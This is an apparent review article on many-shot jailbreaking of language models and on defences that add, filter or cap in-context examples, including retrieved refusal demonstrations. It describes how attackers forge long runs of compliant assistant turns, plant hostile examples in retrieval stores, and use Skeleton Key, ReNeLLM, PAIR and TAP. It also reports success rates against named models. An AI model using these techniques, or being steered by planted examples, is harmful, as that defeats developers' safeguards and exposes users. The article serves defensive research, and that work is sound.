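# Choosing retrieved examples to defend language models against many-shot manipulation

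## Many-shot manipulation and how it grows with the number of examples

Many-shot manipulation steers a large language model into behaviour that its developers trained it to avoid. An attacker fills the model's input with many examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the model imitates them. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking when the aim is a harmful answer. A jailbreak is any technique that bypasses a model's safety training. The attack requires little skill and no access to the model's internals, but the model must accept very long inputs.

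Some defences work on that same text. Before the model answers, a separate component chooses which examples go into the input. It can add examples of safe conduct, exclude examples that look hostile, or limit the number of examples. Added examples make the model slower and more expensive to run, so a defender wants to know how much protection a given amount of text provides. That depends on why a long run of examples overrides safety training, which researchers disagree about.

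### Context, tokens and shots

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the new request. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the usual window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. That was too small to hold hundreds of worked examples. A year later, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

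In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) uses the standard illustration, a list of English words with their French translations. Given the list and one more English word, the model supplies the French. Each example is called a shot and is usually a request and a reply. Users routinely rely on this ability, for instance to get a report in a house style or to sort messages into categories they have made up.

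Chat models also depend on special tokens that label each stretch of text as an instruction from the operator, a message from the user, or a reply by the model itself, called the "assistant". Ackerman and Panickssery explain that developers optimise the assistant text in training, so it mostly shows the model behaving well. An attacker who forges a long run of assistant replies gives the model a false record of its own behaviour.

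### The attack and its success rate

Anthropic's summary is based on the 2024 paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues. They arranged hundreds of harmful requests, each with a compliant reply, as one long conversation and put the request they wanted answered at the end. They then gave the model this invented conversation as a single input. The model refused the final request as usual when a few pairs came before it, but often complied when there were hundreds.

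The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer according to a judge, which is normally another model. The figures below give this rate as a percentage for Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, on four kinds of harmful request.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
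| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to inputs of nearly 70,000 tokens, although the discrimination column nearly levels off. Milder misbehaviour took fewer examples. About eight shots made Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time. On yes-or-no questions that probe for psychopathic traits, around 128 shots made all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) give the unwanted answer nearly every time. A separate part of the team repeated the attack with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reached a 31% success rate at 128 shots, compared with 2% for the best earlier technique on record against Claude 2.0.

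The examples did not have to share a subject with the final request. When the request was about deception, examples covering every other topic still worked, but examples about discrimination alone did not. Anil and colleagues concluded that variety matters, and that a long and varied enough set of examples might get a model to comply with almost any request.

### The scaling law

Success rates are a coarse instrument. A model that refuses every time after four shots and every time after eight shows 0% at both, though it may have moved a good way towards complying. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the reply is improbable and falls to zero as the reply becomes certain. Plotted against the number of shots, the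 average followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots in front of the request.
- P is the probability of the harmful reply given those shots and the request. The logarithm is the natural one, and E stands for the average over many requests and draws of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. When K is zero, C is simply the value at one shot. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is then a straight line, and C fixes its intercept.
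- α is the exponent, the slope of that line. The larger it is, the more each further example helps the attacker.
- K is a floor, the value that the curve approaches however many shots the attacker adds.

As an invented example, let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be 0. One shot then gives a negative log-likelihood of 8, or a probability of about 0.03%. Four shots reduce the negative log-likelihood to 4 (1.8%), 16 shots to 2 (13.5%), 64 to 1 (37%) and 256 to 0.5 (61%). Each halving requires four times as many examples, but the rapid growth of context windows has made this less of an obstacle for attackers.

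If the developer trains the model further and doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 256 shots instead of 64 to reach 37%, which only delays the attack. If the developer instead leaves C at 8 and halves α to 0.25, reaching 37% takes 4,096 shots, and with α at zero no number of examples would help the attacker. Raising K also works, since a floor of 2 keeps the probability under 13.5% at any length. In general, the number of shots needed to bring the first term down to a level L is (C/L)^(1/α), so changes in α affect it far more than changes in C.

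In the real curves, the negative log-likelihood covers every token of one exact text, so it can reach several hundred for long replies. The probability of that text is then negligible even for a model that will readily write something equivalent, so the trend is more informative than the level. The formula also has no finite value at zero shots, because of the term n^(−α), although Anil and colleagues call the intercept the zero-shot likelihood. In an appendix they fit a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, with one more fitted constant, n_c. This variant is finite at zero shots and described small numbers of shots better on one of their tests.

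The power law is worrying because it also holds for harmless tasks such as logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. Anil and colleagues inferred that a defence might find it hard to block the attack without also impairing that learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents. Changing the labels of the fake conversation shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope, so a filter that looks for the standard labels does not solve the problem. Ackerman and Panickssery later found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

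### What the first mitigations changed

Anil and colleagues also tested which part of the curve a defence changes. Ordinary safety training, whether by imitation of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewards (reinforcement learning), raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. One of their figure captions describes the intercept as falling, but the body text and the lower zero-shot probability of harm both fit a rise. They then trained directly against the attack, using harmless replies to hostile inputs of up to ten shots, and tested on inputs of up to thirty. Again the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same, and the floor K did not change significantly. This is equivalent to doubling C in the worked example. Anthropic described the result as merely a delay. That may not be true of all fine-tuning, since Ackerman and Panickssery report a much flatter slope with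 their own training method.

Of two changes to the prompt, one worked better and the other had little effect. Placing twenty refusals before a 205-shot attack cut its success rate from 61% to 54%. Placing a written warning before the attack and a shorter one after it cut the rate to 2%. The warnings kept the rate near zero at every length tested, from 8 to 205 shots, but Anil and colleagues report only success rates for both changes, without fitting an intercept or an exponent. The near-zero rates could therefore come from a flatter slope or from an intercept so high that 205 shots are too few to overcome it. In the latter case, a longer attack would eventually succeed.

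The paper also has a minor inconsistency about the 61%, which is described as the result for deception requests in the main text but for 256 questions across all four categories in the appendix. The appendix's description fits the table above better, because the table's four columns average 59% at 205 shots, while deception alone is at 73%.

### Context length as a rival explanation

In the experiments described so far, more shots always meant more tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two effects. They built three sets of harmful examples that each fill a context of 128,000 tokens, with 128 long examples in the first, 512 shorter ones in the second and 2,048 even shorter ones in the third. At any given length, the sets therefore differ in the number of examples. In the open models Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the success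 rate followed the number of tokens rather than the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the full 128,000 tokens.

Kim and colleagues then changed the content of the examples. Harmless questions with helpful answers worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. So did one harmless example repeated until the context was full. Even lorem ipsum filler text weakened refusals, and on the Llama 3.1 models it worked better than the harmful examples. The topic of the examples made no consistent difference, which contradicts the finding about variety on Claude 2.0. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write new examples.

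The curves also had a dip in the middle, which a power law in the number of shots cannot produce. Success was high at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the context grew, and recovered near the maximum.

The dummy text result overturns the earlier account less than it first appears to. The main experiments began the prompt with a hostile instruction that already pushes the model towards compliance. With a harmless instruction in its place, the models mostly resisted until the longest contexts. So the result largely shows that length strengthens another attack. The test set was also only fifty requests, though they were clear-cut. Another comparison suggests that safety training is part of the cause. In Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training, harmful examples did more damage than harmless ones, as Anil and colleagues would expect. After instruction training, harmless examples did more damage.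 Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and that training plausibly taught the model to resist long runs of harmful examples but not long runs of anything else.

Newer work suggests that the content of the examples also matters. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) varies the share of harmful examples in the context and finds that a larger share makes the attack more successful on every model tested, while benign examples act as evidence in the other direction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, trace the attack's growing strength to a stepwise drift in the model's internal representation of the request. Most likely both content and length matter, in proportions that vary by model.

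The two accounts lead to different expectations for a defence that itself adds text. If examples work as evidence about what sort of reply comes next, then safety demonstrations, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, are evidence for refusing, and more of them should help. But if their benefit follows the same kind of curve as the attack, the early demonstrations help most, and a fixed number of them becomes less effective as the attacker adds shots. The drop from 61% to 54%, with twenty refusals against 205 hostile examples, seems to fit this second pattern. Anil and colleagues also found that after enough fine-tuning, examples of good conduct no longer made good conduct more probable. They measured this without hostile examples in the same context, so it is only a hint that a well-trained model may have little left to gain from demonstrations.

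If length is the danger, each example the defender adds helps the attack slightly. Ten refusals of 100 tokens each, again an invented figure, would lengthen a hostile input of 100,000 tokens by 1%, which can hardly matter. Added to a request of 200 tokens, they would bring the total to 1,200, just past the early weak zone that Kim and colleagues found under hostile instructions. Five refusals would bring it to 700, well inside that zone. The defender should then add little text and preferably remove some.

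Kim and colleagues did not test refusals, however. Their harmless examples show an assistant that answers whatever it is asked, and they think the models pick up a general tendency to respond. Because a refusal demonstrates the opposite, their results are a good argument against padding a prompt but a weaker one against safety demonstrations.

### The threat in 2026

The plain attack has lost most of its effectiveness against large commercial models. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 shots and no defence. At 256 shots, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. The attack succeeds much more often on small open models, with rates of 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The main table lists both of these rates at 32 shots, but in the test of longer attacks, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen rises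 from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at the largest number tested. Despite this discrepancy, the small models are clearly more vulnerable than the large ones.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), of the security company Adversa AI, tested a later model, GPT-5.4. Harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form drew no harmful answers in fifty attempts. They conclude that safety training has hardened the newest models against raw examples. However, fifty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the prompts held only a handful of examples, while the many-shot attack uses hundreds. The multimodal study, which combines images with text, found that attack success rose with the number of harmful examples on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. The growth that Anil and colleagues described has therefore not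 disappeared, even where the starting success rate is now low.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov also report that reworked forms of the attack succeed where plain examples fail. This fits a remark in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks.

Resistance also does not reliably carry over from one release to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers many kinds of automated jailbreaks, not many-shot attacks specifically. It counts 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which was tested on half as many families of attack. At least four out of five judges agreed that each answer was harmful. Fable 5.1 lost most of the improvement that Fable 5 had made over Opus 4.8. An operator who drops a defence because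 the current model resists attacks without it may need that defence again after the next release.

### How hostile examples enter, and what a selector can do

The obvious method is to write the whole false conversation in a user message. Anil and colleagues note that the basic attack needs a programming interface, since chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert invented turns. Operators can also strip role labels from user messages. Neither obstacle reliably stops the attack, because it still works with different labels.

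An attacker can also reach the model through stored examples. Many applications keep a store of examples and add a few to each prompt to improve the answer. They choose them by retrieval, a search for the stored items that best match the request. The usual method turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists, and picks the examples whose embeddings are closest to the request's. If outsiders can write to the store, for instance because the application saves past conversations for reuse, an attacker can plant hostile examples there. The application itself then adds them to prompts, possibly those of users who have done nothing wrong.

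The selector sits between the store and the model and decides which retrieved examples enter the context, how many, and where. It can add examples, especially safety demonstrations. Adding examples is the only measure that works the same way on both routes, because nobody has to recognise the hostile text. Chen and colleagues assume that a defender can add to the attacker's context but not otherwise change it.

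A selector can also leave examples out. This is natural for the store, where each example is a separate item that the selector can inspect and reject. Removing examples from a user's message means editing what a customer wrote, which could damage a legitimate request that happens to contain many examples. Even so, Anthropic reports its best results from classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model.

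Finally, a selector can limit the number of examples. In the Claude 2.0 figures, a cap of sixteen would have kept the plain attack below 6% in every category, while 205 shots reached 73% in one of them. Capping the examples drawn from the store does little harm, since few applications need hundreds per request. Capping those in the user's message means shortening the context window. Anthropic called this the simplest complete remedy but declined to adopt it because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. If Kim and colleagues are right about length, the cap has to count tokens, since a few very long examples can fill a context as well as a thousand short ones.

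## Safety demonstrations: examples of refusal placed in the context

A safety demonstration is an example in the context that pairs a harmful request, one whose full answer would help someone do damage, with a reply that withholds that help. Most of these replies are flat refusals, but a reply can also decline to explain explosives and offer a safe chemistry experiment instead.

A written safety instruction describes good conduct but gives no example of it. Operators usually put it in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. When they attach it to the user's message instead, it is called a self-reminder. The warnings that cut the 205-shot attack's success rate to 2% were also instructions. An ordinary task example does show conduct, but only a helpful answer to a harmless request.

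Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, used instructions, an ordinary example and a safety demonstration in one experiment. One of the instructions began "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". The ordinary example was a question about the capital of France, with the answer. In the safety demonstration, a user asks how to hack into someone's account, and the assistant declines because hacking is illegal and violates privacy.

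The user might instead ask for the same hacking method as part of a story in which an unscrupulous character explains it. If the assistant again declines, the exchange is still a safety demonstration, because a full answer would give the same help whatever the wording. It may even be more useful than the plain version, which mostly shows a model what it would do anyway. Without any jailbreak, six of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested already gave safe answers to more than 94% of plainly harmful requests.

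A harmless request that sounds alarming does not make a safety demonstration, whether the assistant answers or refuses. If a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux machine and the assistant gives the command, the pair is an ordinary task example. A defender may still want such pairs in the example store to limit over-refusal. If the assistant refuses, the pair is an example of over-refusal.

Deciding which requests are harmful takes judgement. In *SG-Bench*, a test of how well safety training holds up under different prompts, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) report finding doubtful entries in public collections of harmful requests, such as one asking how to make someone feel that they are not good enough. They filtered the collections with Llama-Guard-7B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human annotators on about 94% of a sample. If the annotators were right,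 a store that relied on this classifier alone would mislabel about one request in sixteen.

### In-Context Defense

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei et al., 2023) introduced this method as In-Context Defense. The defender writes a few harmful requests with refusals, formats them as earlier turns of the conversation, and places them before the user's message. This requires no change to the model's parameters and no inspection of the user's message. The paper also introduced an In-Context Attack, which uses the same format but replaces the refusals with harmful answers.

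The added text can be very short. Chen and colleagues place a single sixteen-word demonstration after the user's request, consisting of a question about bypassing security checks and a refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines. It adds the same number of tokens however many hostile examples the attacker supplies. The original defence gives every request the same examples, whereas later methods retrieve examples to suit the request.

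Wei and colleagues also argue mathematically that a limited number of examples can shift a model's behaviour in either direction. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the Bayesian form that Wang and colleagues use. On this view, a model's training has left it with several possible patterns of behaviour, each with some initial weight. Every example in the context multiplies the weight of each pattern by the probability of that example under the pattern. With only two patterns, safe and unsafe, this gives

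odds of safe behaviour after k examples = initial odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

where r for each example is the probability of its reply under the safe pattern divided by its probability under the unsafe pattern. A refusal of a harmful request has an r above one, and a harmful answer has an r below one.

In a hypothetical case, the odds of a safe reply start at 100 to 1, and each hostile example halves them. Ten hostile examples reduce the odds to about 0.1 to 1, a 9% chance of a safe reply. Adding two refusals that each double the odds raises the chance to 28%. If each refusal instead multiplies the odds by ten, the chance rises to 91%. The defence depends heavily on how much more a refusal counts than a hostile example, which the formula does not specify.

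The theorem by Wei and colleagues covers contexts that contain only safe examples or only hostile ones, but a defender under attack faces a mixture. In their experiments with mixed contexts, the defence had a modest effect, reducing the success rate of an attack with ten hostile examples from 87% to 56%. The twenty refusals that Anil and colleagues placed before 205 hostile examples had even less effect.

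### The argument for refusals, premise by premise

The case for safety demonstrations against many-shot manipulation has three premises:

1. Examples in the context pull a model's behaviour towards what they show.
2. Refusals therefore pull it away from harmful answers.
3. A few refusals can outweigh many hostile examples.

There is good evidence that models imitate the examples in their context. The power law that Anil and colleagues found holds for harmless tasks as well as for jailbreaks. In a case closer to safety, Mou and colleagues asked thirteen models to judge whether a reply was safe, first with no examples and then with three handwritten examples of such judgements. The examples lowered the error rate for ten of the models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it fell from 43% to 16%. Examples also have effects unrelated to their content, since even filler text weakened refusals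 in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

The evidence that refusals counteract harmful examples is mixed. In-Context Defense lowered attack success in both tests above, but examples of good conduct stopped helping the model that Anil and colleagues had fine-tuned. In Bayesian terms, if a model already gives nearly all the weight to the safe pattern, further evidence for that pattern adds almost nothing. A jailbreak takes weight away from the safe pattern, and refusals could then restore some of it.

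The claim that a few refusals can outweigh many hostile examples is the weakest of the three. In the two-pattern formula, if each hostile example halves the odds of refusal, twenty refusals cancel 205 hostile examples only if each refusal multiplies those odds by about 1,200. A factor of two is too high for long attacks, since 205 shots succeeded only 61% of the time. But even with a lower factor, each refusal would still have to offset about ten hostile examples.

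Anil and colleagues also describe a simplified model of in-context learning, which they use only to explain where the power law comes from. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. In the simplified model, a single unit of attention gives every example equal weight and passes on the average. If this were extended to a mixed context, twenty refusals among 225 examples would get about 9% of the total weight, which suggests their effect would be small. However, Anil and colleagues report a similar trend for shorter attacks, where refusals make up a larger share, so the number of examples probably doesn't fully explain the small effect.

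A defender could try to make each refusal more effective by choosing it to match the request or by moving it closer to the point where the model answers. The defender could instead train the model on refusals. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned a model on attacks paired with refusals and cleaned the input. Each measure helped somewhat, and together they significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness without harming ordinary in-context learning.

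### How examples interact with a system prompt

Operators often use examples together with a system prompt, and Wang and colleagues tested whether each makes the other more effective. They compared a role-oriented prompt, which defines what the model is (a safe and harmless assistant), with a task-oriented prompt, which defines its job (to give helpful, accurate and safe responses). Both prompts also told the model to refuse harmful requests.

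Wang and colleagues then added three examples to each prompt, either ordinary ones or refusals. The requests came from four public collections, the best known being AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions. They put each request through six jailbreaks, none of them a many-shot attack, such as giving the model a persona without rules, forbidding it to refuse, or hiding the request in a poem. They used another model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, to judge whether each answer was safe.

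The study covers open models from Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta with at most eight billion parameters. The full comparison has five rows. Qwen3-8B appears twice, once answering directly and once reasoning at length first, which Wang and colleagues call think mode. Each figure is the percentage of jailbroken AdvBench requests that the model answered safely.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
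|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, think mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Used alone, both system prompts increase the share of safe answers. Averaged over the five rows, the role prompt adds 19 percentage points and the task prompt adds 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding examples helps the role prompt but hurts the task prompt. By their averages, ordinary examples raise the role prompt's share of safe answers by 2.0 points and refusals raise it by 2.2, while ordinary examples lower the task prompt's share by 6.6 points and refusals lower it by 8.7. They recommend combining a role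 prompt with refusals, and using a task prompt without any examples.

The first half of that conclusion is weakly supported. The averages for the role prompt leave out think mode, while those for the task prompt include it. Averaged over the same five rows as the task prompt, the role prompt gains 0.1 points from ordinary examples and loses 0.9 from refusals. Even without think mode, the table gives an average gain of 1.4 points from ordinary examples, not 2.0. Six jailbreaks on 520 requests make 3,120 attempts per condition, so chance alone can produce a difference of about one point between two conditions. Across all four collections, the average effect of examples is negative for both prompts: −0.6 and −0.9 points for the role prompt, −3.0 and −4.0 for the task prompt. The standard deviations range from 3 to nearly 8 points.

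The task prompt does lose more than the role prompt, however, and some of its losses are far too large to be chance. Ordinary examples lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's score by 21 points on AdvBench and 14 on HarmBench. But they raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 and 8 points, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the harm to task prompts consistent.

They explain the difference with two mechanisms. In the Bayesian one, safe examples fit the role of a safe assistant, so they add weight to the safe pattern. The other is distraction. A model's attention adds up to a fixed total, so adding examples reduces the share that goes to the instruction. Ignoring the user's request, an instruction of L₀ tokens followed by L_F tokens of examples receives a share of roughly L₀/(L₀ + L_F). A 30-token instruction followed by 90 tokens of examples would receive about a quarter.

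However, both mechanisms should affect both prompts. A refusal fits the task of giving safe responses and the role of a safe assistant equally well. The two prompts are also similar in length (22 and 26 words), and both come before the examples, so the examples should dilute them about equally. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from refusals to their length, but the one refusal they print is slightly shorter than the ordinary example.

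They did not measure attention, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses. Mou and colleagues did measure it, and saw attention move from the harmful request to the surrounding text when they added a jailbreak. This supports the general idea of distraction, but it does not explain why distraction would affect one style of prompt more than another.

The experiment also did not test refusals without a system prompt, which is how In-Context Defense originally used them. It therefore measures what refusals add to an instruction, and they may have a larger effect without one.

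### When added examples weaken a defence

Ordinary task examples carry the clearest risk. Combined with a task prompt, they left both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat less safe than with no defence. No row of the table shows refusal examples making a model less safe than it was undefended, even where they removed much of the prompt's benefit.

Ordinary examples can also weaken a role prompt. Mou and colleagues added three, drawn at random from a public set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, to a role prompt and then attacked ten open models with six jailbreaks. The share of harmful answers rose on every model, in the worst case from 19% to 36% on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. The average share was 26.8% with no defence, 15.5% with the role prompt alone, and 24.1% with the role prompt and the examples, so adding the examples removed about three quarters of the prompt's benefit.

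Mou and colleagues combined their examples with the role prompt, so their results contradict the claim that examples help such prompts. Wang and colleagues cite their study but say that the harm it found is specific to task prompts. On the same collection of requests, ordinary examples raised the harmful share for Llama-2-7B-Chat by 6.5 points in Mou and colleagues' study but had no effect in Wang and colleagues' later one.

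The choice of examples may explain the gap. Alpaca pairs show an assistant carrying out many kinds of instructions, which is close to what a jailbreak asks for, while a question about the capital of France shows very little of this. This would fit Kim and colleagues' suggestion that harmless examples teach a general tendency to respond. The studies also used different judges, which greatly affects the absolute figures. In a comparison by Mou and colleagues, Llama-Guard-7B marked 44% of Mistral's answers as harmful, while Claude 3 marked 71%.

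Adding the examples did not increase harmful answers from the three commercial models in the earlier study. The rate fell from 6.6% to 5.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 16.0% to 14.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it stayed near zero for Claude 3 Haiku. These models are now old, but the results suggest that the damage from adding examples depends on the model and may be smaller in stronger ones.

Refusal examples did the most harm in think mode, though they also lowered safety when the model answered directly. In think mode, they reduced safe answers from 90.8% to 77.6% with the role prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step is another point at which the attack could reframe the request, but they did not test this. The evidence comes from a single small model, but an operator whose model reasons before answering should not assume that refusal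 examples will help.

*PANDAS* (2025) reports that, against many-shot attacks, placing randomly drawn refusals at the start of the prompt increased the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that a self-reminder became less effective as the number of shots increased, and made the attack more successful at 128 shots. The written warnings that worked so well on Claude 2.0 may therefore not work on other models either.

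A selector therefore needs the option of adding no example. On the open models, retrieved task examples could cancel most of the effect of a safety instruction, though an operator may not think of them as part of the defence. An operator who tests the instruction alone and adds the examples later will overestimate how safe the application is.

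## Choosing safety demonstrations by retrieval

In-Context Defense puts the same few example refusals before every request. The same refusal about explosives might precede both a request for a forged bank message and a request for racist propaganda. A defender could instead keep a large store of refusals and pick the ones that most resemble each request. If a closely related refusal influences the model more than an unrelated one, this gives more protection with the same amount of text.

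Retrieval of this kind predates In-Context Defense. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tried it on chatbots that tended to produce abuse or to agree with abusive users. They retrieved demonstrations from a store of 42,000 conversations in which someone writes something offensive and gets a constructive reply. They compared random selection with two similarity searches, one based on shared keywords and one on embeddings. When the test conversations came from the same dataset as the store, both searches led to safer replies than random selection. On a second dataset, the keyword search had no clear advantage over random selection, though demonstrations of any kind still helped.

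### How Safety Context Retrieval works

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks. This team is different from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who add one fixed demonstration to every prompt. Three of the four authors had earlier worked on In-Context Defense, which the paper uses as a baseline. They presented the work as a poster at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop.

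The store starts with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each with a refusal. They come from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 requests and replies released with *WildTeaming at Scale*. A seven-billion-parameter model converts each request into an embedding, or vector. The search uses only the request embeddings and returns each matching request with its refusal.

When someone identifies a new jailbreak, the defender adds entries for it to the store. A model that is vulnerable to the new jailbreak can't supply refusals of it, so the defender takes ordinary harmful requests and rewrites each one in the form of the new attack. The defender then gives a safe model only the ordinary version, which it refuses easily, and attaches that refusal to the rewritten version. Chen, Wei and colleagues add 100 such pairs per attack. A person should check the refusals, but nobody has to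 retrain a model, and several models can use the same store.

Suppose a user now asks the model to finish a half-empty table whose caption contains a garbled request for hate propaganda. The defence handles this in five steps:

1. The embedding model converts the user's text into a vector.
2. The selector computes the similarity between this vector and every vector in the store.
3. It takes the K most similar entries, with K set to four in the main experiments. If the store has entries for this kind of attack, they will probably be other half-empty tables, each followed by a refusal.
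4. It places these entries before the user's text, inside a written instruction to help in a safe and ethical manner.
5. The model reads all of this and answers.

The selector always adds four refusals, even to a question about a cake recipe. It picks refusals of the harmful requests closest to the question. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured the effect on three standard tests of ordinary ability. Average scores rose from 64.4% to 68.0% in programming, fell from 70.3% to 69.1% in school mathematics, and stayed at 63.3% in general knowledge. These tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure over-refusal well, and that is the harm four refusals in a row would be most likely to cause.

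### Fixed examples against an unfamiliar attack

Chen, Wei and colleagues motivate the method with an attack called Skeleton Key. The user claims to be working in a secure research environment and asks the model to answer everything and only add a warning to sensitive material. The false conversation shows the model agreeing, and the harmful request follows. This attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with no defence and 40.6% with In-Context Defense, averaged over three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B).

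They then rewrote the fixed examples in the form of a different known attack, ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing a table or a piece of code. Skeleton Key attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time, slightly worse than with plain refusals. Examples tailored to one attack gave no extra protection from another, so a defender with a fixed set would have to know which attack to expect.

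A selector can only do better if it recognises the attack. To test this, Chen, Wei and colleagues added a few entries for one attack to a store of unrelated harmful requests, then checked whether the four entries retrieved for a new prompt belonged to the same attack. With 8 to 16 matching entries, accuracy was close to 100% for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, even in a store of 50,000, of which 16 entries are about 0.03%. Accuracy was lower for the third attack, which translates the request into Marathi. The researchers point out that the store already contained some multilingual requests. Retrieving one of these would count as a miss, though it might work just as well.

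### Results by attack and model

The main experiments cover seven attacks. GCG-T appends a string of odd characters that an optimiser has found to weaken refusals. The in-context attack places 50 harmful requests with compliant replies before the real request. PAIR and TAP use a second model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the other three attacks as newly discovered and add 100 entries to the store for each. All figures are attack success rates in percent, and the first four columns are averages over the three models.

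| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | In-Context Defense | Retrieval | Retrieval, Llama | Retrieval, Qwen | Retrieval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | 34.9 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| In-context, 50 shots | 45.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| PAIR | 33.3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 |
| TAP | 29.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
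| Translation | 13.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

Retrieval has the lowest average in every row. Its margin over the better baseline ranges from 1.7 points on the translation attack, where there was little room to improve, to 19.1 points on Skeleton Key. The three newly discovered attacks have about 100 test prompts each, so a rate of 20% on one model is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The first four attacks seem to have about 400 each, since their percentages are multiples of a quarter point.

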